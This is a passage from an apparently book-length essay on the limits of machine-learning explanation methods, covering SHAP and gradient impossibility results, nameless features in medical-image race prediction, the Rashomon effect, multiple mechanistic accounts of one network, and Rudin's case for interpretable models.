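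The results for trees are less dramatic than they look. Every tree that fits in a computer has limited depth, so in principle SHAP is informative about any real tree once the user knows the limit. But with a limit of 50 questions, the reduction in complexity could be too small to matter. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows only whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is.

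### How far an alarm is sure to persist

For gradients, a short calculation shows how much the answer depends on curvature. Suppose an image has a score of 0.8 and a gradient of size 1, and the detector raises an alarm above 0. Let β be the limit on curvature, meaning the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. At a distance *r* from the image, in any direction,

score ≥ 0.8 − *r* − (β/2) *r*²

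The alarm is certain to persist until the right-hand side reaches 0, which happens at

*r* = (√(1 + 1.6β) − 1) / β

| Limit on curvature (β) | Distance within which the alarm must persist |
|---|---|
| 0 (a linear score) | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 |
| None | 0 |

Without a limit on curvature, nothing follows about any other input, however close.

Engineers could get part of this assurance without any explanation. If they know that the gradient never exceeds 5, they can guarantee the alarm up to a distance of 0.8/5 = 0.16. Learning that the gradient at this image is only 1 extends the distance to 0.52 if curvature is at most 2, and to 0.24 if it is at most 20. If curvature is unlimited, the distance stays at 0.16 because the slope could jump to 5 right beside the image, so limiting the slope is not enough to make gradients informative.

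Even 0.52 is a short distance for an image. If an image has 10,000 pixels, each scaled from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.0052 moves it that far. A second satellite pass would produce an image much further away. The alarm may well persist for that image too, but the gradient cannot guarantee it.

### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Users of SHAP often ask a more modest question, such as whether the score would rise or fall if an object were slightly longer. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined whether feature attributions can answer it. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the score minus the average score over a baseline, as the SHAP values did above. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature,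 each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, often an all-black image, to the actual input, and multiplies that average by the difference between the two.

Suppose a user sees only the attribution and must decide whether the score rises or falls with length near the current value. Let *p* be the lowest chance of a correct answer for any model in which it rises, and *q* the lowest chance for any model in which it falls. Someone who tosses a coin has *p* = *q* = 0.5, and someone who always answers "rises" has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. The theorem shows that with a complete and linear attribution, no way of reading it can achieve

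*p* + *q* > 1

so none is guaranteed to beat guessing. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviours, such as "the score responds to this pixel" and "it does not".

A detector with one feature, length, shows why. Completeness requires length's attribution to equal the score minus the average score. Suppose a 12-metre object scores 0.8 and the average is 0.3, so the attribution is +0.5. One detector's score might peak at 11 metres and another's at 13, yet both could give 0.8 at 12 metres and average 0.3. Making the object slightly longer would lower the first score and raise the second, but the attribution is +0.5 for both. The proof for many features similarly changes the model far from the input until the attribution has the desired value. It only requires the class of models to include simple piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

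Gradients do not have this problem for small enough changes, since they depend only on the model's behaviour at that input. The more elaborate methods do worse here because they mix in the model's behaviour at other inputs, which is irrelevant to the question.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) likewise find that SHAP and LIME cannot reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features. To see how this can happen, suppose a detector gives 0.9 to every object on a road. Off the road, it gives 0.9 to bright objects and 0.1 to dim ones. Brightness therefore makes no difference to the score of an object on a road. But if half the background objects are on roads and half are bright, SHAP gives "dim" a value of −0.1 for a dim object on a road. An analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that a brighter object in the same place would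 have scored higher.

A theorem about the worst case doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tables of data, including one of credit applications, and three sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, measured how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some tables, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

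The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel and a radiologist wants to know whether a region or a mark matters. The SHAP software for images also hides whole blocks of pixels together, so it was unlikely to rank individual pixels well. A heat map could fail this test and still pick out the right part of the chest. The result for tables is harder to dismiss because people do ask about the features used there.

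### Running the detector again

A more direct way to find out whether something matters is the erasure test that researchers use on heat maps, which works without a map too. If a doctor suspects that a pneumonia detector is responding to the marks of a portable X-ray machine, an engineer can blank out the marks and run the detector again. A fall in the score from 0.9 to 0.2 would show that they mattered for this image. (The blanked patch might itself confuse the detector, so it would be sensible to try several ways of filling it.)

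Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random queries will settle such a question if the detector's slope has a known limit. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels, the slope is at most 1, and the question is whether changing those pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and would never report one for a detector that does not use those pixels. A computer can do this easily, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Extending the same calculation to 20 pixels gives roughly 200 million runs.

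Direct queries also need the limit on slope. Without it, they fail the test of informativeness for the same reason weak counterfactuals do, since a weak counterfactual is the result of one successful query. This suggests a narrower reading of "uninformative". The applicant who learns that £200 more a month would have led to approval has learned something true about that one variation, but can't infer the verdict for £300 more, or for £200 more combined with a new address.

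Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation should account for only one decision. They answer that every practical method probes the model on other inputs, so its explanations depend on how the model behaves on those inputs. This is convincing for gradients and SHAP, whose numbers mean little unless they indicate what would happen if the input changed, but less so for counterfactuals, which state a checkable fact about a particular input.

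### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

The theorems concern what an explanation guarantees across a broad class of functions, but training does not pick a function from that class at random. A fitted launcher detector might be much smoother than the class requires, in which case its gradients could be informative. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist, but someone still has to show that the detector in use is one of them.

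Limiting a model's slope does not by itself make SHAP reliable. The theorem about guessing still holds for models with limited slope, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows that SHAP scores can be misleading for such models too ("Lipschitz" refers to a limit on slope).

Low curvature helps attributions reflect a model's slopes. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that a class of attribution methods must give each feature its slope times its difference from a baseline, plus a remainder. The result covers complete and linear methods that use a single reference input as the baseline and give nothing to features that never affect the output. If small changes in the model cause only small changes in the attributions, the size of the remainder is at most *LdM*/2, where *d* is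 the number of features, *M* is the largest curvature, and *L* measures how strongly the attributions respond to changes in the model. With *L* = 1, ten features and a curvature of 0.01, the remainder is at most 0.05, and the attributions are nearly as good a guide to the slopes as the gradient. With the same *L*, 10,000 pixels and a curvature of 2, the limit is 10,000, which is useless for scores between −1 and 1, although the true remainder may be far smaller.

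The mathematics in the 2025 analysis applies to any list of numbers, and Günther and colleagues say that it covers images, although at one point they describe their results as concerning tabular data. The problem may be even worse for images, because SHAP mixes feature values from different inputs, for instance the upper half of one patient's X-ray with the lower half of another's. In one of the paper's examples, real data occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs. Changing a model's scores outside that slice can then produce almost any SHAP values without changing its output for any real case.

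SHAP has one clear success. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested explanation methods on models that were sums of separate parts, so the true contributions could be calculated exactly. On models fitted to house prices, criminal records and credit records, SHAP recovered the contributions almost perfectly, while LIME was often far off. On 2,000 artificial formulas, the errors of all the methods grew with the number of features and with how much the features interacted. Typical neural networks have more interactions than the models in these tests. SHAP's success is compatible with the theorem about guessing. In both of the one-feature detectors above, +0.5 was the correct contribution of length, but it did not show which way the score would move.

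Extending SHAP to cover interactions brings back the problem of length. Jessica describes such an extension in a blog post about a 2023 talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Günther's co-authors. It assigns values to pairs, triples and larger groups of features as well as to single features, and it represents a model exactly once the groups are as large as the model's largest interaction. With 20 features, the explanation of one output has 210 entries if the groups stop at pairs, and 1,048,575 if all 20 features can interact.

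Researchers disagree about what to do with flawed methods. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes a new definition of the scores that avoids all the known unsatisfactory cases, although new ones could still turn up. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026), a position paper, calls for sounder foundations instead. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* criticizes "explainability perfectionism" and treats the known flaws mainly as guidance for future research.

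The complaint is fair when the user can check the explanation. If a heat map highlights the marks that a portable machine leaves on an image, an engineer has a reason to blank them out and run the detector again. If the map was wrong, the engineer has lost only a few minutes.

A rejected loan applicant is in a weaker position, because the bank chooses the explanation and the applicant usually can't run the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study whether an outside auditor, or applicants who pool their decisions and explanations, could at least detect inconsistencies, and prove bounds on how many queries this takes. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations are suitable for auditing or other high-risk uses. That seems right for a bare list of SHAP values. A bank could instead state that its model approves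 every applicant with no missed payments and an income above £30,000. This rule is a perfect anchor if it is true, and one rejected applicant who meets both conditions would refute it.

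## Learned features without names, and different models that perform equally well

An applicant can check the bank's rule because it uses income and missed payments, concepts that both sides already understand. A neural network's middle layers hold whatever features reduced its errors in training, and people may have no words for them. An explanation that uses those features could be short and true but mean nothing to its reader.

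### Self-reported race in X-rays

In the best-known case, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists generally believe this is almost impossible. The study treats race as a social category, so there was no reason to expect a signal in any particular organ or tissue.

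Gichoya and colleagues used nine collections of medical images, three of them large sets of chest X-rays. They measured the networks' performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network gives a random patient from a group a higher score for that group than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, even at hospitals that had supplied no training images. They reached 0.87 and 0.90 on two collections of chest CT scans from other sources, and 0.81 on mammograms.

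The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Bone density differs on average between the groups, so they clipped the brightest parts of the images, where bone shows up. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96, though they concede that some bone may have remained visible. A network trained on images with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results, although balancing the diseases may also have left fewer images to train on.

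Filtering the images did not isolate the signal either. A low-pass filter keeps the broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks did well on high-pass images that the team's radiologists could not recognize as X-rays. Predictions were still better than chance at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels.

The researchers also could not trace the signal to one part of the image. When they divided each X-ray into nine squares, removing any one of them made little difference to the model's accuracy, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. The erasure test doesn't work here, because blanking out one source of information reveals little if the same information is available everywhere else. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate the features responsible.

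### What later studies could name

Part of the signal has since turned out to be quite simple. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced nearly 300,000 X-rays to the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey. Using only these percentages, their best model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.99 for networks that saw full images. The 0.77 may be an error, because the paper pairs it with an accuracy of 68.5%, and a neighbouring model on the same data has nearly the reverse (an AUC of 0.68 and an accuracy of 77%). Several other models reached 0.74 or 0.75, so the finding holds even if the 0.77 is wrong.

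*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the way hospitals take and process the images also influences the predictions, partly because of biases in the original collections. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well at other institutions but predicted race poorly, apparently by relying on known confounders, which are other characteristics that happen to differ between the groups. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction in medical imaging largely to non-biological confounders. This general claim is weakly supported, because the comparison covered only White and Asian patients whom a network had classified with more than 95% confidence.

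In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) make the most direct attempt to name the features. They train a classifier, then train an image generator to produce realistic X-rays that the classifier scores the same way as the originals. A program then varies the generator's internal settings one at a time and keeps those that most change the classifier's score. Finally, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looks at pairs of images that differ in one setting and tries to describe the difference.

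The panel described three attributes for a network that predicted whether a patient was Black. A more conspicuous skeleton raised the score, while a larger upper lung and a higher collarbone lowered it. The panel judged the last two to be likely confounders. A higher collarbone is typical of X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine. Because Black patients have higher hospitalization rates, the panel had expected a higher collarbone to raise the score. Its best guess was that the bedside images in this collection included an unusually large share of White patients.

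These findings are not a full account, because nobody has shown that grey levels, camera settings and the panel's attributes together reach the AUC of the original networks. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) still describes the relevant features in radiology as not apparent to human observers. The signal is probably a mixture of many weak cues, most of which have ordinary names. If so, a full explanation is difficult partly because it would be so long.

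A network that can learn to predict race does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained networks to diagnose diseases, froze them, and then measured how well a small add-on could predict race from their internal features. The AUC was 0.64 on the original hospital's images and 0.62 on another's. On the second hospital's images, cropping to a box around the lungs reduced the AUC for race to 0.59 and hardly changed the AUC for diagnosis (from 0.742 to 0.738). Cropping did not reduce the AUC for race on the original hospital's images. Still, engineers can apparently weaken a signal somewhat without being able to say what it is.

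### Patterns too faint to see

In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that ordinary photographs contain nameless features. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a network label it wrongly. The researchers used such changes to alter each photograph in a standard collection of small images in ten classes, so that an existing network assigned it to the next class in the list. They then gave the altered photograph that label. To a person, every label in the new collection looked wrong.

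A new network trained on this collection correctly classified 43.7% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. It cannot have learned this from the visible content, which pointed to the wrong class every time. The faint changes must have carried patterns that also occur in normal photographs and help to predict the class.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In a published reply the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes that fooled a network but taught a new network nothing useful, so some of these errors are specific to one model. Ang Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), found that the faint patterns are much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of images. The patterns may also not be completely invisible to people. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of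 slightly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the one altered towards "cat" a little more often than chance, even when neither photograph looked anything like a cat.

### Whether people can acquire the missing concepts

People can learn new concepts, and they have already learned some from machines. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied these positions, and all four then did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

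Medicine offers possible examples too. Lang and colleagues found that a paler eyelid margin raised the score of a network that predicts poorly controlled blood sugar from photographs of the eye. The panel suggested that the paleness might be a subtle sign of changes in the eyelid's oil glands, which are more often diseased in people with diabetes. If further research confirms the link, doctors will have a new sign to look for. Another network gave higher scores for low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, when a patient wore more eyeliner. Eyeliner is a familiar concept, and this explanation exposed a flaw, since the network was probably using eyeliner to identify women of reproductive age, among whom low haemoglobin is common.

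Lang and colleagues report that in some cases experts could see the change in an animation but could not describe or make sense of it. Naming such a feature would not help much unless the experts could also learn to recognise it in new images.

When people cannot see a feature, they could measure it instead. Doctors cannot see potassium in a patient's blood, but laboratory tests measure it, and doctors have learned what high and low values mean. Engineers could likewise write a program that measures some fine texture in an X-ray and then study what goes with it. This would make a nameless feature usable, but each feature would need its own research project. Researchers could not finish this work for a network with thousands of such features, so the obstacle is temporary for any one feature but may well be lasting for a whole network.

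### Two cues that always occur together

Even if every feature had a name, the data might not settle which ones a detector should use. Suppose engineers train a missile-launch detector on two yes-or-no cues: engine heat and a track shaped like a missile's climb. In the training data, every launch has both and nothing else has either. The detector uses the formula from the first section, with a weight for each cue:

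score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁ · heat + *w*₂ · shape − 3)))

When the two cues agree, only the sum of their weights affects the score, so any two weights that add up to 6 give identical scores on all the training data and on any test data like it. The table compares four such detectors on a launch, a gas flare (hot, but not climbing) and a missile that is still climbing after its engine has cut out. The last two columns use SHAP to divide the launch score between the two cues, with the training data, half of which is launches, as the background.

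| Weight on heat | Weight on shape | Launch | Gas flare | Missile, engine off | SHAP, heat | SHAP, shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 | −4 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.48 | −0.02 |

The first two detectors have opposite explanations, and both are correct. The fourth detector treats a missile-like track as evidence against a launch. No engineer would have intended this, but testing on similar data could not detect it.

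Training does not determine the difference between the two weights either. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its cue. Since the two cues always have the same value, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. If the starting weights are random, an explanation based on the final weights is therefore at least partly random too.

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all the models in a class *F* that are nearly as good as the best one, *f**:

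{ *f* in *F* : loss(*f*) ≤ loss(*f**) + *ε* }

The loss measures how badly a model does, and *ε* is how much worse a model may be and still count. In the example, the set includes every pair of weights that adds up to 6, as long as none with another sum does better by more than *ε*. (A large Rashomon set may also contain a model simple enough to read.)

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. For example, they trained several networks to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The networks' accuracy was about equal on ordinary test images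 but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data, a variation that an engineer who had trained only one network would not have seen.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Real cues seldom coincide perfectly, but correlation is enough to cause trouble. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that no ranking of correlated features by importance can have three properties at once:

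- It is faithful if it puts feature *j* above feature *k* whenever the model gives *j* more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for two correlated features, *j* and *k*, training can produce one model in which *j* is more important and another in which *k* is. A complete ranking must put one first, say *j*. If the ranking is also stable, it puts *j* first for the second model too, so it is not faithful to that model, in which *k* is more important.

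As Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, this argument is very simple and depends almost entirely on its assumption. They argue that the assumption holds whenever two features are interchangeable in the data and the training method has no built-in preference between them. Two retrained models then disagree half the time about which feature ranks higher. A computer has checked their proofs, but such a check cannot establish that a real dataset meets the assumptions. Their example of income and debt-to-income ratio would not exactly meet the interchangeability condition, since the two are correlated but hardly interchangeable. They also report a survey of 77 public datasets in which 68% had unstable rankings.

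They also try to predict the size of the effect. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use income, it removes much of the error that the debt ratio could have removed. By their formula, if the two features have a correlation of *ρ*, the one used first ends up with 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times the importance of the other. At *ρ* = 0.9 this is 5.3, but in their simulations the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They describe such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

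Their remedy is to train 25 or more models, average the SHAP values, and report a tie where the order of the features is unstable. The average describes what the data and the training method support, which is useful to a scientist who wants to know whether income matters for repayment in general. It could mislead someone who uses one particular model. In the launch example, heat and shape would tie when averaged over many retrainings, but an analyst whose detector relies on heat alone needs to know that a gas flare will set it off.

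Most users also don't need this much stability. Caraker and colleagues worry that a lender's stated reasons for refusing a loan could change with the random seed. But a lender that trains one model and keeps it can give reasons that are faithful to that model and don't change from day to day. A rejected applicant can still object that an equally accurate model might have approved the loan. No explanation of the lender's model can resolve that objection, because it concerns the choice among models.

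So multiplicity doesn't prevent engineers from explaining a detector that already exists. Each of the four launch detectors has a definite response to a gas flare, and running it once on a flare shows what that is. More data can also shrink the Rashomon set. A few hundred labelled flares would rule out the first and fourth detectors, and some missiles with their engines off would rule out the same two and any other that relied mainly on heat. Engineers can't shrink the set this way when the deciding cases are missing, as they are for a nuclear attack. They can then find out which cue their detector uses, but not which cue it should use.

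### Several accounts of one network

A single trained network can also have several explanations of how it works inside. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested methods from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithm a network carries out. They trained a tiny network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so about 25 numbers describe it completely.

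Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and then work out what each unit in it computes. Méloux and colleagues checked every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logical operations such as "and" and "or", or 45,543 in total.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that match its intermediate steps. XOR, for example, can be computed as "one or the other, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Researchers test a match by altering the network's internal values at those places and checking that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found matches that passed this test perfectly for both, 159 in total.

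The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that results from such small networks may not carry over to large ones, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should have to show why.

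Some of these accounts conflict less than you would expect from the totals. If 85 different parts of a network can each perform the task alone, then the claim "this part is enough" is true of all 85, and the network has spare capacity. The accounts conflict when someone claims that one of those parts is the way the network computes its answer.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Under the looser definition of a full explanation, which concerns only outputs, a table with four rows fully explains the XOR network for inputs of exactly 0 or 1. All 45,702 accounts of the network's insides are consistent with that table. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants only to predict or control a network could accept any account that lets them do so reliably. An engineer who plans to repair a launch detector by changing a few of its units needs more, because two accounts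 that fit all the past outputs may predict different results from the change. The engineer can test the change on a copy of the detector, using images that include some gas flares.

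## The objection that detectors can be built simple enough to read

Most of the difficulties so far concern networks that are already trained. Engineers could avoid them by building a detector that people can read from the start. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, by which she means both models too complicated to understand and models that a company keeps secret.

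Rudin starts from the point that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, which Rao later stated as a theorem. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of the explanation's answers to ignore. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, add that in general the only way to find where such an explanation differs from the model is to probe for the differences.

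Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own formula, which included race, to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal record, so a formula that includes race can imitate a score that never uses it.

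Günther and colleagues reach a similar position from their theorems, conjecturing that a model can have useful local explanations for all its inputs only if it is already simple. These arguments don't help an engineer whose readable detector misses half the launchers, so Rudin's case also depends on her claim that readable models are not necessarily less accurate.

### Why a simple model may exist

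Caraker and colleagues saw the existence of many equally good models as a problem, but Rudin sees it as a reason to expect a readable one among them. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measure the distance between two models by how much their outputs differ. They assume that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. They then fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible inside the Rashomon set. Each ball has a complex model at its centre, so it also contains a simple one. If four balls fit, at least four simple models are nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

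Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the set should be large when a task is noisy, meaning that the inputs don't settle the outcome. If 30% of applicants with a certain credit record default, no model can predict from the record which ones will. A complex model will fit random patterns in the training data and do worse on held-out applicants. When engineers notice this, they switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share perform about equally well.

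This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that it is hard in general to prove whether a particular Rashomon set contains an interpretable model.

Rudin also concedes that the effect may be weaker where there is little noise. Her example is computer vision, where an image that contains a chair always contains a chair, and where very complex networks dominate. Detecting launchers and diagnosing pneumonia are both image tasks, but they have plenty of noise, since a launcher under a net can look just like a fuel truck and radiologists disagree about X-rays. Instead, the assumption about distance seems to fail. Nobody has found a readable function of individual pixels that comes close to a good X-ray network, so even a very large Rashomon set of networks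 might contain no readable model.

### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a short series of if-then statements that a reader checks in order. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
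4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An official might have written this from experience, but a program found it by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but here it took less than a minute.

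On data from a Florida county, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per defendant. (If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake, since 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.) However, COMPAS was designed by experts, not learned from data, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if the company published it. So the comparison is better evidence against keeping models secret than against making them complex.

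A scoring system adds up points. Another of Rudin's examples is a scoring system that gives one point each for at least two prior arrests, at least five prior arrests, any arrest under a local ordinance, and release from prison between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts a point for release at age 40 or older. For a total of *s* points, the risk of arrest within three years is 1 / (1 + e^(1−*s*)). Someone released at 22 with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73%. The formula has the same form as the two-feature launcher detector's, but its weights are whole numbers.

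Generalized additive models replace the weights with curves:

log-odds = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each *f* can have any shape, so the effect of age can rise, level off or fall. Designers often add terms for pairs of features, which readers can view as heat maps. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. Doctors wanted to know which patients they could safely treat at home. The model had a term for each of 46 features and for ten pairs. The age term is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 from age 85. The terms are on the log-odds scale, so this difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8.

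Caruana and colleagues also recount why an earlier project, in the 1990s, rejected neural networks for this task even though they were the most accurate models. A rule-learning program had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. But a program that used the pattern to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't find out what similar patterns the networks contained.

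The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, but as one graph among 56. An expert could delete the term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected a similar cause.

Even when a term is visible, the reader needs to know enough medicine to distrust it. Deleting the term may also not fully fix the problem, because wheezing is another of the 46 features and its curve could include some of the same effect.

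Some additive models are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that popular programs such as the explainable boosting machine, a descendant of Caruana's method, produce curves and heat maps too jagged for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike restricts each pair term to a lopsided bell shape and reports accuracy comparable to that of standard additive models on six tabular datasets. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different programs for fitting additive models can suggest different insights. So readers can see exactly what one of these models does, but some bumps in its curves may not reflect anything about the patients.

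### Accuracy on tables of data

Several direct comparisons support Rudin, but *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a case in which the readable model did worse, as measured by AUC.

| Task | Additive model | Opaque models |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default (Rudin and colleagues) | 0.806 | 0.789 (boosted trees), 0.792 (neural network) |
| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.858 | 0.846 (random forest), 0.849 (boosted trees) |
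| Return to hospital within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.783 | 0.767 (random forest), 0.784 (boosted trees) |
| Prediction task in *Evaluating Explanation Methods* | 0.900 | 0.917 |

The loan data come from a competition whose organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached, because they expected no readable model to do as well. The results varied by about 0.025 between test sets, too much to rank these models with confidence, which fits Rudin's argument. A decision tree with only seven leaves also matched the opaque models, at about 72% accuracy. However, one of the 23 features, an "external risk estimate", is apparently the output of an earlier model, so part of the prediction had already been done. The boosted trees rely heavily on this feature and the additive model hardly uses it, but a readable tree that used it would not show the reasoning behind the estimate.

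Broader comparisons are less favourable. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 tables, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. In one of the 2025 rankings, the explainable boosting machine had 1,292 points and the leader 1,569. Under Elo, that gap means the leader should win about 83% of comparisons between the two. Elo ignores the size of the wins, however, so a low-rated model could have lost most of its comparisons by margins too small for a bank or hospital to notice.

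Opaque models have improved since then. The leaders are now large networks that are trained in advance on artificial tables and take the labelled rows of a new table as part of their input. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developers of one such network, ranks their strongest version first in all five of its rankings. The standard version is rated 1,866 and its predecessor 1,631, so the newer one would be expected to win 79% of comparisons between them. In *TabAbax* (2026), Cheng, Gao and colleagues report that their own network of this kind came only 11th in a field that had grown to 99 methods. Ratings from different years are not comparable, so these figures don't show how far the explainable boosting machine now trails. They do make it hard to defend a general claim that explainable models are as accurate as opaque ones on tables.

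Readable models have been improving too. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a readable neural network that, in its designers' tests, beat standard readable models on nearly every tabular dataset and came close to the best opaque ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking on yes-or-no tasks, so a poor result from one method is weak evidence that the others would do poorly too. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out a known weakness of additive models, which lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features.

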